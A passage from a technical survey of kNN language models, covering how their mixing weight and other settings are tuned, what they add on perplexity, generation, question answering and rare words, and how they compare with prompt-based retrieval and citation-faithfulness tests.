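With only one neighbour, p_kNN is either 0 or 1 for every token, so a high λ would be risky. More neighbours give a more reliable distribution and allow a higher λ. He and colleagues saw no difference in speed between k = 8 and k = 1,024, so a large k adds little prediction time, though it makes the trace longer. The best k for perplexity may not be best for another task. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* uses 16 neighbours for its main results on grammar, because that setting gave general gains on sentences with rare words.

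Xu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1. The default temperature of 1 was close to the best with the approximate distances that Faiss returns, but not with exact distances, where it gave up to 3.7% worse perplexity than the best temperature in some set-ups. They think the original experiments happened to work well at 1, which hid the importance of this parameter.

A temperature tuned for one kind of distance may not suit another. Khandelwal and colleagues squared the distances for WikiText-103 but not for their other collections. Distances of 10 and 11 differ by 1, while their squares differ by 21, so switching between the two means tuning the temperature again. The three parameters also affect one another, so searching over combinations is safer than tuning one at a time. When Xu and colleagues replaced approximate distances with exact ones at the default temperature,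 the best λ fell from 0.27 to 0.18.

### Letting the mixing weight vary with the context

A single λ gives the datastore the same weight whether a retrieved passage nearly matches the current text or only vaguely resembles it. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* kept λ at 0.25 throughout, with uneven results. It tested whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The datastore raised the larger model's accuracy from 41% to 70% on relative clauses with rare words, but lowered it from 96% to 95% on subject–verb agreement with common words. The study proposes giving some retrieved examples more weight than others.

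Xu and colleagues calculated how low perplexity could go if λ were chosen perfectly for each token. They used whichever of the two distributions gave the true token more probability. Perplexity would fall to 14.23, compared with 19.17 for the best fixed λ and 21.75 for the base model. No working system can reach 14.23, because that requires knowing the true token in advance, but the gap between 14.23 and 19.17 leaves a lot of room for improvement.

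The small network that He and colleagues use to decide which searches to skip predicts λ from four kinds of input:

- the context vector
- the base model's highest probability for any token
- the entropy of the base model's distribution, which measures how widely it spreads its probability
- counts from the training text for the last one to four tokens: how often the sequence occurs, and how many different tokens follow it

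The network that predicts λ is trained to make the true tokens of held-out text as probable as possible, with a penalty on large values of λ that discourages use of the datastore. Training takes a few minutes. An earlier version was trained only to classify whether the neighbour distribution would do better than the base model, and it chose which searches to skip no better than chance.

All of these signals are available before the search, but they are more useful for saving time than for improving predictions. When He and colleagues separated the two effects, they found that most of the benefit came from choosing which searches to skip, and that varying the weights on the remaining searches added little. The network also cannot account for whether a search found anything relevant.

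Drozdov and colleagues instead set λ after the search, using the distance to the nearest retrieved key. Normalising the weights discards this distance. They sort the held-out queries by it, divide them into 32 equal groups and tune a separate λ for each. To make a prediction, the system uses the λ for the group that the query's distance falls into. On the WikiText-103 test set, perplexity fell from 16.12 to 15.50.

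Tuning so many values risks overfitting, so Drozdov and colleagues tuned the groups on one half of the validation set and chose the number of groups on the other half. Perplexity kept falling up to 128 groups on the first half but stopped improving at 16 to 32 on the second.

Varying λ can also make up for a smaller k. With 64 neighbours, varying λ gave a validation perplexity of 15.90, better than a fixed λ with 1,024. But the improvement depends on the text. On a collection of books, test perplexity fell only from 43.93 to 43.58. Drozdov and colleagues also removed from the WikiText-103 datastore every passage that shared eight or more consecutive tokens with the evaluation text. Varying λ then improved perplexity by 0.02, so on Wikipedia text the distance signal seems to help mainly by identifying near-copies.

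*kNNProxy* (2026), which uses nearest neighbours to help detect machine-written text, adjusts k, the temperature and λ for every query. It estimates the error of each retrieval and relies more on the neighbours for tokens whose estimated error is below the text's median. In any of these systems, the log has to include the values used for each token, because the distances alone are not enough to reproduce a prediction.

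### Why mixing helps when the datastore adds no new text

On WikiText-103, the datastore contains only text from the base model's training set. Khandelwal and colleagues conjecture that memorising this text in the weights makes the model worse at representing which contexts are similar, whereas a datastore keeps every example without changing the vectors.

Their evidence is the copy that had memorised its training text. Mixing it in lowered perplexity by only 0.1 points, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. On its own, the copy had a validation perplexity of 28.59, far worse than the original's 17.96. Xu and colleagues repeated the test with their own model. After 92 further rounds of training without dropout, the overfitted copy had a perplexity above 1,700 on new text, and mixing it in lowered the original's perplexity only from 21.75 to 21.73. Both tests make it unlikely that the datastore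 helps simply by remembering more, but they don't show directly that the quality of the vectors is the reason.

Xu and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time and identified three causes.

The most important factor was that the datastore uses the vector that goes into the final feed-forward network, while the base model's output layer uses the one that comes out. The learned output layer that recovered about 55% of the gain without any stored examples also used the input vector. Alone, it had a worse perplexity than the base model (22.58 compared with 21.75), but mixing the two lowered perplexity to 20.35. Mixing in a similar layer that used the output vector lowered it only to 20.69. The two predictors that use different vectors apparently make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them.

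A second, surprising cause was the inaccuracy of the search. With approximate neighbours and approximate distances, perplexity was 19.17. Recomputing the distances exactly raised it to 19.67, and finding the exact neighbours as well raised it to 19.74. Xu and colleagues suspect that exact search overfits because the datastore holds the base model's own training text, and that small errors counteract this. They suggest the same explanation for He and colleagues' finding that shorter keys improved perplexity.

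This seems to contradict Khandelwal and colleagues, who got better results with exact distances. The third cause, temperature, explains part of the conflict. Once Xu and colleagues tuned the temperature for each set-up, exact distances did better than approximate ones on the full datastore, but exact neighbours still did slightly worse than approximate neighbours. A builder therefore has little reason to use exact search to improve perplexity.

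These causes do not fully explain the gain. Search errors and temperature affect its size, but only if the datastore holds examples worth retrieving. The learned output layer falls well short of the datastore, even with up to nine rows per token instead of one. Mixing the base model with an independently trained copy gave a perplexity of 18.94, slightly better than the datastore. But adding a datastore still helped when Xu and colleagues were already combining several models, so it is not just a substitute for a second model.

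Another possible explanation for the kNN-LM's advantage is that the base model's last layer is too limited to produce some of the distributions that a kNN-LM can. Chiang and colleagues tested this by freezing the last layer and searching for input vectors that would make it reproduce the mixed distribution. The vectors they found gave a perplexity of 16.76, close to the kNN-LM's 16.92 and far below the base model's 20.13. The last layer can therefore express these predictions, but this does not explain why the earlier layers fail to supply it with the right vectors.

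Chiang and colleagues propose that irrelevant detail in training text partly explains why adding a datastore helps. A training sentence might explain that driving was dangerous because the speaker had left a party drunk. The party has nothing to do with the danger, but a model may fail to make the same prediction when the party is missing. To test this, they invented 500 villagers with one to five children each. Every training sentence described a villager before naming a child, and the test sentences left out the description. A fine-tuned GPT-2 XL did much worse than a perfect learner would, and adding a datastore helped. The same happened with Mistral 7B, a larger model. A small network trained on the datastore's keys and values did better than the datastore on the villagers (a perplexity of 10.76, compared with 17.69) but worse on WikiText-103. Chiang and colleagues say that the reasons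 for the method's success remain partly unclear.

Some of the gain comes from repeated text. Drozdov and colleagues removed passages from the WikiText-103 datastore that shared long runs of words with the test text. The gain in test perplexity shrank from 2.53 to 0.60, so most of the benefit on this benchmark came from those passages. On the books, the gain shrank only from 7.02 to 5.98, so the vectors must also pick up looser similarities. In one case, a biography of Napoleon described places that "were thronged from pit to" *gallery*. The nearest entry came from a book that described a theatre as "crowded from pit to" *dome*, which is the wrong word. The sixth-nearest entry had the right word and came from another book, where a storm of feeling swept "from stall to" *gallery*.

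## Measuring what the datastore adds

The early evidence for kNN-LMs came mostly from measuring perplexity on existing text. Developers usually have other goals, such as better answers or better writing. When researchers tested for those directly, the datastore helped much less and sometimes made results worse.

### The original perplexity results

Khandelwal and colleagues ran four main comparisons, all with base models of 247 million weights:

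| Base model's training text | Datastore | Test text | Base model alone | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | the same text | WikiText-103 | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | the same text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

The first row is not comparable with the others, because that model predicts whole words and the others predict word pieces.

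The third row was the most surprising. A model trained on all 3 billion tokens scored 15.17, so searching the larger collection worked better than training on it. A datastore of 1.6 billion entries was enough to beat that model, and perplexity was still falling at 3 billion. But both networks had the same number of weights, and one that small may not be able to absorb 3 billion tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues did not report results for a larger network, or for adding a datastore to the model trained on all 3 billion tokens.

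The fourth row shows results for a model trained on Wikipedia and tested on books. The datastore closed about 63% of the gap between that model and one trained on books, without any further training.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether simple word matching would help as much. They mixed the base model with one that counts short word sequences, and perplexity improved by only about 0.2 points. Searching by vector therefore finds useful similarities that exact matches of a few words miss.

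Larger base models gain less. Cao and colleagues gave four sizes of GPT-2 a datastore of WikiText-103. OpenAI had left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training text, so here the datastore held new material. They also fine-tuned each model on the same text, which makes a useful comparison:

| GPT-2 weights | Base model alone | With datastore | Fine-tuned instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 24.89 | 15.62 | 14.76 |
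| 345 million | 18.29 | 12.95 | 12.78 |
| 774 million | 15.80 | 12.21 | 11.10 |
| 1.5 billion | 14.39 | 11.30 | 10.16 |

Fine-tuning gave lower perplexity at every size, but it damaged other abilities. The average score on nine classification tests fell from 67.45 to 60.84 after fine-tuning, but only to 67.24 with the datastore. The datastore greatly lowered perplexity but did not improve these scores.

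### How perplexity can improve while most tokens get worse

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) counted how many tokens a datastore helps. The model was a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103, and the datastore held the same text. The datastore lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but it made only 42% of the true tokens more probable and the rest less probable. For verbs, pronouns and adjectives, it helped less than 40% of the time.

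Both results are possible because mixing at λ = 0.25 can raise a token's log loss by at most 0.288 but can lower it by much more. In the Anzac Day example, it lowered the log loss of *honour* by 2.37.

Suppose a fraction g of tokens gain as much as *honour* did, and all the others suffer the largest possible loss. Average loss still falls if

g × 2.37 > (1 − g) × 0.288,

which is true when g is above 0.108. In this extreme case, perplexity would improve even if 89% of tokens got worse.

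The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the gains in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6, an average gain of 0.16 per token. The 58% of tokens that got worse lost between 0 and 0.288 each, so the other 42% must have gained between about 0.38 and 0.78 on average.

The gain on *honour* came from a datastore passage that matches the test text almost word for word for two sentences. A user writing new text may rarely see gains like it.

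Perplexity can even rank two systems in the wrong order. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) compared two trained memories, which are networks that supplement a base model's predictions without a datastore. On a sample of Wikipedia text, a Mistral model had a perplexity of 9.959 alone, 8.660 with one memory and 7.441 with the other. The memory with the worse perplexity, 8.660, answered more questions correctly.

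### Does the system write better?

To test this, Wang and colleagues took 5,000 passages from the WikiText-103 validation and test sets. The system read the first 100 tokens of each passage and wrote the next 150, with and without the datastore. They scored the results with several automatic measures:

| Measure | Better score | Base model alone | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE: overall similarity to human text | Higher | 0.773 | 0.793 |
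| Perplexity of the writing according to GPT-3 | Lower | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| RankGen: how well the continuation fits the opening | Higher | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Overlap with the names in the real continuation | Higher | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Repetition | Lower | 0.57 | 0.53 |

No model was consistently better. The small gain on MAUVE reversed with top-k sampling, which chooses among the 40 most probable tokens, and adding the datastore lowered the score from 0.807 to 0.793. Judging by the overlap in names, the datastore did not reduce invented names, even though it was built from encyclopedia articles.

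Three English teachers and editors then compared 45 pairs of continuations. They preferred the base model's text 51% of the time and the kNN-LM's 49%. They found 37% of the choices difficult, and all three agreed on only 17 pairs. Both systems made serious mistakes. In the base model's text, a person born in 1584 was still alive in 1742, and in the kNN-LM's text, a northbound road curved both northeast and northwest.

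This comparison used only 135 judgements. Even if they were all independent, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way, so the comparison could have missed a modest preference for either system. It does rule out an improvement as obvious as one might expect from the fall in perplexity.

One reason for the poor result is that a perplexity test always supplies a human-written context, whereas a system generating text has to continue its own output. Wang and colleagues found that as the generated text grew longer, the neighbour distribution spread out faster than the base model's, and the two disagreed more. They suggest that queries computed from machine-written text drift away from the human-written contexts in the datastore.

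The limit on losses also doesn't protect generated text. Sampling from the mixture is equivalent to sampling from the neighbour distribution with probability λ and from the base model otherwise. At λ = 0.25, about 37 tokens in a 150-token passage come from the neighbours, however poor the neighbours are. The exact number depends on the sampling method, because most methods remove unlikely tokens first. A bad set of neighbours adds at most 0.288 to the loss on one token in a perplexity test, but during generation it can put a wrong word into the text, and every later prediction builds on that word.

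Better tuning might help, since Wang and colleagues used parameters chosen for perplexity. They suggest using the datastore only when its distribution is very confident. Their experiments covered only Wikipedia text and datastores of a little over 100 million entries. They also tested TRIME, a related system that trains the model with retrieval from the start. Retrieval from its datastore lowered perplexity from 17.0 to 15.5 but again did not improve the generated text.

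### Classification, questions and reasoning

Geng and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, on 22 datasets. Their base models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used the general datastore of 610 million tokens and a second one built from 3,940 mathematics textbooks. They chose the parameters that gave the lowest perplexity and kept them for every task.

The table gives scores for the two Llama models with the general datastore. The first row is the average of their nine classification results.

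| Test | Llama 2 alone | With datastore | Llama 3 alone | With datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classification tests | 71.37 | 71.84 | 73.48 | 73.43 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.18 | 22.53 | 23.64 | 24.00 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 22.72 | 22.53 | 25.14 | 24.48 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 41.81 | 38.31 | 44.88 | 43.94 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 69.37 | 70.32 | 73.95 | 73.95 |
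| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 14.83 | 12.05 | 45.72 | 44.28 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 30.69 | 32.08 | 39.67 | 39.01 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that a datastore helps with simple tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and report gains on eight of the nine classification datasets. The averages support a weaker conclusion, since Llama 2 gained half a point and Llama 3 gained nothing. Llama 3's fall from 70.76 to 61.37 on one test cancelled its other gains. Some of the gains are also tiny. On CommitmentBank, every score is a multiple of 1/56, so Llama 2's rise from 50.00 to 51.79 is probably one more right answer out of 56.

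Some gains also had little to do with finding relevant text. The mathematics textbooks raised Llama 2's score on film reviews from 79.74 to 82.55. For one review that the system got right this way, Geng and colleagues found that the retrieved passages were positive in tone but irrelevant. They describe the success as more a coincidence than a sign of ability. The same textbooks lowered the model's score on recognising politically extreme news from 64.15 to 50.39.

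Most reasoning scores fell. With the textbook datastore, Llama 2 scored 13.48 on GSM8K, still below its score without a datastore. Mistral's GSM8K score rose slightly, from 36.30 to 36.45, but Geng and colleagues attribute this to randomness, since the datastore hardly changed its predictions.

A retrieved passage can match the context well and still lead the kNN-LM to a wrong answer. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the base model correctly answered Tesco. One retrieved passage had the words "Supermarket giant" followed by *Asda*, and the kNN-LM answered Asda. Another question asked for the total of three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The base model correctly answered 11. The neighbours included a scheduling puzzle with "a total completion time of" 10, and the kNN-LM answered 10. Both retrieved contexts were reasonable places to find a supermarket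 or a number, but the right answer depended on the whole question.

Geng and colleagues then tested whether a different mixing weight, λ, would solve the problem. For HotpotQA and OpenbookQA (a set of science questions), they searched for the λ that gave the right answers the highest probability. The best value was close to zero, which means making almost no use of the datastore.

They also tested the effect of perfect retrieval. For three tasks, they built a datastore from the questions and answers, including those in the test, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours. The base-model scores match those of Llama 3.

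| Test | Perplexity, base model | Perplexity, with datastore | Score, base model | Score, with datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 255.76 | 9.41 | 55.80 | 95.60 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 | 8.91 | 23.64 | 46.40 |
| HotpotQA | 158.26 | 8.15 | 25.14 | 49.85 |

The improvement is large, so poor retrieval must have caused much of the earlier failure. But perplexity on Natural Questions fell by a factor of more than 12 while the score only doubled. Geng and colleagues take this result as an upper bound on how well a kNN-LM can reason.

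That conclusion may be too strong, because a low mixing weight could also explain the result. Even if every neighbour gives the right token, mixing corrects the base model's wrong first choice only when the base model gives that choice a probability less than λ ÷ (1 − λ) above the right token's. Geng and colleagues considered values of λ up to 0.3 in their main experiments, and at 0.3 this limit is 0.43. If the perfect-retrieval test used similar values, the mixed prediction could still have been wrong where the base model was confident in a wrong token, even with every neighbour giving the right one.

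A larger datastore does not seem to make much difference. Wei and colleagues tested kNN-LMs with a datastore built from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. The average score on five question-answering tests rose from 32.81 to 33.16 for Llama 2 and from 32.12 to 32.57 for Mistral. On Natural Questions, Llama 2 scored 23.16 with the datastore and 23.18 without it. They set λ to 0.1, so the datastore could do little to raise or lower the scores.

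### Does it help with rare words?

Khandelwal and colleagues read examples in which the neighbour distribution had done much better than the base model, and from these they judged that a datastore helps most with names and facts. Because they chose examples where the datastore had helped, this evidence shows that it can help with a rare name, but not how often it fails to.

Nishida and colleagues measured the datastore's benefit on all test tokens, using the largest GPT-2 model. They first split WikiText-103 into new training and test sets, so that the test articles contained more rare words and phrases. This alone reduced the benefit. Adding the datastore lowered perplexity from 14.37 to 10.74 on the original split, and from 17.30 to 15.68 on the new one.

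They then compared the average probability that each distribution gave to the true token. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the datastore, the neighbour distribution did worse than the base model, and the difference was largest below 1,000 occurrences. It matched or beat the base model only on the most common tokens:

| True token | Occurrences in datastore | Neighbour distribution | Base model |
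|---|---|---|---|
| *intoxicated* | 5 | 0.137 | 0.518 |
| *FreeBSD* | 6 | 0.029 | 0.320 |
| *recommendation* | 966 | 0.016 | 0.309 |
| *song* | 67,141 | 0.525 | 0.421 |

Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature did not remove this pattern. Rare contexts did not gain more than common ones either.

However, average probability and perplexity can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the base model gives two rare tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and the neighbours give them 0 and 0.5. At λ = 0.25, the mixture gives 0.675 and 0.126. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.40, but perplexity on the two tokens improves from 33.3 to 3.4. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures are not identical, though they expect similar trends. Their result shows that a datastore makes a typical rare token less likely, but not whether a few large gains make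 up for this in perplexity.

*Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, from August 2026, found a clear benefit for sentences with rare words. On these sentences, the larger of its two GPT-2 models improved most on relative clauses. Its accuracy also rose from 71% to 83% on subject–verb agreement and from 69% to 74% on questions with words like *who* or *what*. The smaller model, trained on 50 million words of the kind of language children hear, gained an average of 14 percentage points on sentences with rare words. It lost about 1 point on sentences with common words, though this could be due to chance.

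This does not contradict Nishida and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Nishida and colleagues sorted tokens by how often the predicted token occurs. The grammar study sorted sentences by the average frequency of their content words. The choice between a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one may depend on a common word, such as *is* or *are*, even when the nouns around it are rare. A datastore could help with that choice and still be bad at predicting the nouns.

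Further tests in the grammar study support this reading. Retrieval helped most when the retrieved sentences had the same grammatical structure as the test sentence. Retrieval by word meaning alone mostly did not help. Most of the base models' scores on sentences with common words were already near 90%, which left little room to improve and may explain part of the difference. Even with the datastore, accuracy remained lower on rare words than on common ones.

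A datastore therefore may not help a system produce rare names correctly, even if it contains those names.

### No tests on the newest models

No one seems to have published a test of how a kNN-LM writes, reasons or answers questions with a base model released in 2025 or 2026. Recent papers still use older models. The grammar study used GPT-2. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026), which includes a kNN-LM with 50 million entries as a baseline, used GPT-2 Large and a 2024 version of Mistral 7B.

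*kNNProxy* comes closest to testing a datastore with recent commercial models, because it tests text from eight of them. But it uses the datastore to detect machine-written text, which it does very well, and does not measure whether a datastore improves any of those models.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, trained new models of up to 1.7 billion weights that mix two next-token distributions. The second distribution copies tokens from the text in the model's context, without a datastore, and the model learns during training when to use it. At the largest size, average scores on standard tests rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points. Learning to use the second distribution during training may explain the gain, since a kNN-LM adds one only afterwards. But TRIME was also trained with retrieval, and the text it generated was no better.

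The older results suggest that a datastore would help current models less on public text. The general datastore lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.89 for Llama 2 but only 0.38 for Llama 3, and today's best models are far stronger than either. The gain may be larger on private documents or text written after the base model's training, because even a strong model has not been trained on them.

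### What to measure

Someone who wants better predictions needs evidence of a gain. Someone who wants traceable outputs may accept no gain at all, or even a small loss, and should decide how large a loss is acceptable before running the tests. In either case, these measurements are worth making:

- Perplexity with and without the datastore, on text that resembles the intended use. Repeat the test after removing near-copies of the test text from the datastore.
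- Perplexity of the same base model fine-tuned on the datastore's text. If that is much lower, the datastore has to justify itself in some other way, such as easier deletion.
- The share of true tokens that become more probable, and the sizes of the gains and losses. An average gain that comes from 5% of tokens means something different from one spread over half of them.
- Results by token frequency, reported both as average probability and as average log probability. Include how often the true token appears among the neighbours at all.
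- Scores on the actual task, with λ tuned for that task on separate examples. Include λ = 0 among the values, so that the tuning can reject the datastore.
- Scores with a datastore on the wrong subject. If these improve as well, relevant passages are probably not the cause.
- The number of test questions and the margin of error. A gain of two points on 56 questions is one answer.
- Human comparisons of text that the system wrote itself, at the length users will need. To detect a 55% preference reliably takes nearly 800 independent judgements.
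- The spread of the neighbour distribution as the written text grows longer. If it rises much faster than the base model's, a lower λ later in the text may help.

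## Choosing between mixing, retrieval into the prompt and a trained memory

Mixing distributions is one of several ways to connect a language model to a text collection. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which is more common, finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt. A newer method trains a second network to imitate the neighbour distribution, so the finished system doesn't need to search. The choice affects speed, quality and how far an output can be traced to its sources.

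### Changing the input or changing the output

A prompt-based system splits the collection into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, it compares the question with the passages, by shared words or by vectors, and picks the best few. It then places them in front of the question, and the model reads everything as one long context. The model's weights determine what happens next:

p(y) = p_LM(y | passages, context).

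A kNN-LM leaves the prompt unchanged and mixes retrieval into the output probabilities as a separate term, λ · p_kNN(y). With λ = 0.25, the retrieved entries can contribute at most 0.25 to any token's probability. If a retrieved passage is put in the prompt instead, the builder cannot set how much it changes the prediction. It might raise a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.95, or it might have no effect.

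| | Prompt-based retrieval | kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Unit retrieved | A passage, often hundreds of tokens long | An entry for one token |
| Frequency of search | Once per question, or every few tokens | Every token, unless the system skips some |
| Access needed | Text in, text out | Context vectors and the full next-token distribution |
| Combining facts | The model can read several passages together | Only as far as the query vector reflects them |
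| Tracing | A list of passages the model read, with unknown effects | An exact amount of probability for each entry |

The choice often depends on how much access the user has to the model. Min and colleagues point out that retrieval into the prompt works even when a model's internals are hidden, which is how companies offer many of the strongest models. A kNN-LM needs at least the model's next-token distribution. A second model can compute the key and query vectors, as in some systems Min and colleagues tested, but the two models must share a vocabulary, because otherwise their probabilities do not refer to the same tokens.

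Retrieval into the prompt and kNN-LM differ in how well they can combine facts. In an invented example, a staff handbook requires one week's notice from employees on probation and eight weeks' from permanent employees, and another page sets probation at six months. Someone hired in March asks in October how much notice to give. A model with both pages in its prompt can work out that probation has ended. After generating "you must give", a kNN-LM searches for similar contexts, finds both rules and adds probability to both *one* and *eight*. The query vector depends on the whole question, but the search doesn't compare the dates.

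A model given several passages in its prompt may still use them badly. In *MLP Memory*, Wei and colleagues tested retrieval into the prompt and kNN-LM on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one passage. Putting five passages in the prompt raised Mistral's score from 20.96 to 29.77 but lowered Llama 2's from 22.72 to 19.60. With kNN-LM, Mistral scored 21.20 and Llama 2 scored 22.66, almost the same as the base models.

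Searching the datastore at every token also makes a kNN-LM slower. On Wikipedia text, Min and colleagues' base model processed 1,829 tokens per second alone and 420 with prompt-based retrieval from 1.2 billion tokens. A kNN-LM with about a billion entries processed 71, even when it opened only one cluster per search. The machine's slow disk slowed both methods. With a smaller datastore of 51 million entries, the kNN-LM reached 184 tokens per second, and its perplexity of 16.8 was still better than the prompt-based system's 18.9.

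### A direct comparison on eight kinds of text

Min and colleagues, who knew of no earlier comparison of the two designs, tested both on the same base model. The model had 1.3 billion weights, and its training text, chosen for its low legal risk, was mostly computer code and legal documents. For prompt-based retrieval, the system used BM25 to find the single block of 1,024 tokens that best matched the current text. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

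These are the perplexities on the test text:

| Test text | Base model alone | Passage in the prompt | kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| Product reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 |
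| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 |

Pythia, a model of similar size trained on a much broader collection, averaged 11.3 without retrieval. The kNN-LM closed 91% of the gap between the base model and Pythia, while putting a retrieved passage in the prompt closed 27%. The prompt-based system searched a collection at least as large as the kNN-LM's in every domain, so a lack of text doesn't explain its smaller gain. Both methods helped most with news, emails and clinical notes, probably because such texts repeat a lot of wording.

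Min and colleagues found two reasons for the kNN-LM's advantage over prompt-based retrieval. One is that it usually does better even when the base model was trained on text similar to the test text. With Pythia, which had been trained on such text, the kNN-LM beat prompt-based retrieval in most cases, though not on code.

The kNN-LM also coped better with unfamiliar text. To find out why, the researchers replaced one part of it at a time with the corresponding part of Pythia. Using Pythia's next-token distribution improved perplexity a great deal, but using its vectors improved it only slightly. The original model's vectors were evidently still good at finding similar contexts in text that the model predicted badly. Prompt-based retrieval cannot take full advantage of a good match, because the model's own output layer has to make the final prediction.

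The test had several limits. A 1.3-billion-parameter model is probably poor at using a passage in its context, and today's large models are far better at it. Each domain had its own datastore of closely matching text, so the search never had to find the right subject in a mixed collection. Min and colleagues also tuned k, the temperature and the mixing weight separately for each domain.

The prompt-based system used one passage at a time. Min and colleagues tried averaging the predictions from ten passages, each in its own copy of the prompt. This lowered perplexity on validation text from 14.8 to 13.5 for news and from 11.1 to 10.0 for emails, but took ten times as much computation. The kNN-LM's perplexity was 7.1 for news and 6.7 for emails. Putting two half-length passages in one prompt gave worse perplexity than using one full-length passage.

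Cao and colleagues found the two methods much closer when they gave four sizes of GPT-2 access to WikiText-103 through each. For the smallest model, the kNN-LM's perplexity was clearly better, at 15.62 compared with 18.46 for passages in the prompt. For the two largest, passages in the prompt did slightly better, at 12.09 compared with 12.21 and 11.21 compared with 11.30. The prompt-based system searched for a new passage every four tokens, which may explain why it did so well. We therefore can't assume that the kNN-LM's advantage is usually as large as it was in Min and colleagues' test.

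Perplexity is also a poor guide to whether a prompt-based system answers questions correctly. On three sets of factual questions in *From Lookups to Lessons*, passages found with BM25 lowered a Mistral model's perplexity on the correct answers from 11.11 to 10.02, but the share of answers that were exactly right fell from 29.97% to 24.54%. Min and colleagues tested their kNN-LM on ten classification tasks, where it raised the average score from 57.0 to 71.1, but they reported no prompt-based result for comparison.

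### What a citation proves

In a typical prompt-based system, the model writes its citations as part of the answer, so it can get them wrong like any other prediction. Someone with the system's log can confirm that the cited passage was in the prompt, and a reader can check whether it supports the claim. Neither check proves that the passage led the model to make the claim.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement. A model may instead answer from its weights and attach a passage that happens to agree, which researchers call post-rationalisation. Readers who see a citation tend to assume that the system checked the source, but a post-rationalised answer may be no more reliable than one given without retrieval.

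A kNN-LM's record shows how much probability an entry added to a token, but the entry's passage may be about something else. For example, a passage about El Niño helped the model predict the date of a U2 tour. The record also doesn't show that the entry was needed, because the base model might have chosen the same token without it.

### Testing whether the model used the passage

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often models give cited answers that do not depend on the passages. Their test has four steps:

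1. Ask a question with retrieved passages in the prompt, and find a number or date that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace that value everywhere in the passages, including their titles, with a false one.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer gives the false value, the model used the passages. If it repeats the original value, the answer came from the weights.

They left out cases where the value also appeared in the question, and most cases where the new answer gave neither value or both. The main test used 800 factual questions with five passages each, and six open models:

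| Model | Weights | Answers that came from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% |

In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers that came from the weights included a citation, about the same proportion as for answers that used the passages. Readers therefore could not tell from a citation whether the model had used the passages or answered from its weights.

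The test is stricter than checking whether the model can answer without the passages. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases, so only 29 counted as answers from the weights.

The percentages depend on how far the false value is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, the rate for the 14-billion-weight model was 8.5%. It rose to 13.3% for changes of 18 to 40 years and 17.6% for changes of 120 to 200 years, presumably because the model was less likely to use an implausible date. A model might also use a passage that agrees with its weights but not an edited one, and the test would wrongly count that answer as coming from the weights. An early version of the test roughly doubled the measured rates because it left the titles unedited, so a model could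 still read "2016" in the title of a passage about the 2016 Olympics.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a similar rate on questions based on Wikipedia, where about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents trained by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than those of the model they were trained from, and one agent's were slightly less faithful.

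### Which signals detect the problem

Editing passages and asking again is too slow for every answer, so Abbas and colleagues tested ten signals that might identify the unfaithful citations more cheaply. They scored each signal by how often it ranks an answer from the weights above an answer from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages over the six models include:

| Signal | Average score |
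|---|---|
| Change in the prediction at the disputed value, with and without the passages | 0.79 |
| The same change, measured over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing or keeping individual passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim, according to a checking model | 0.51 |

The best signal works because a model that already gives the right date a high probability changes its prediction little when a passage confirms it. Probabilities measured only with the passages present were mostly useless.

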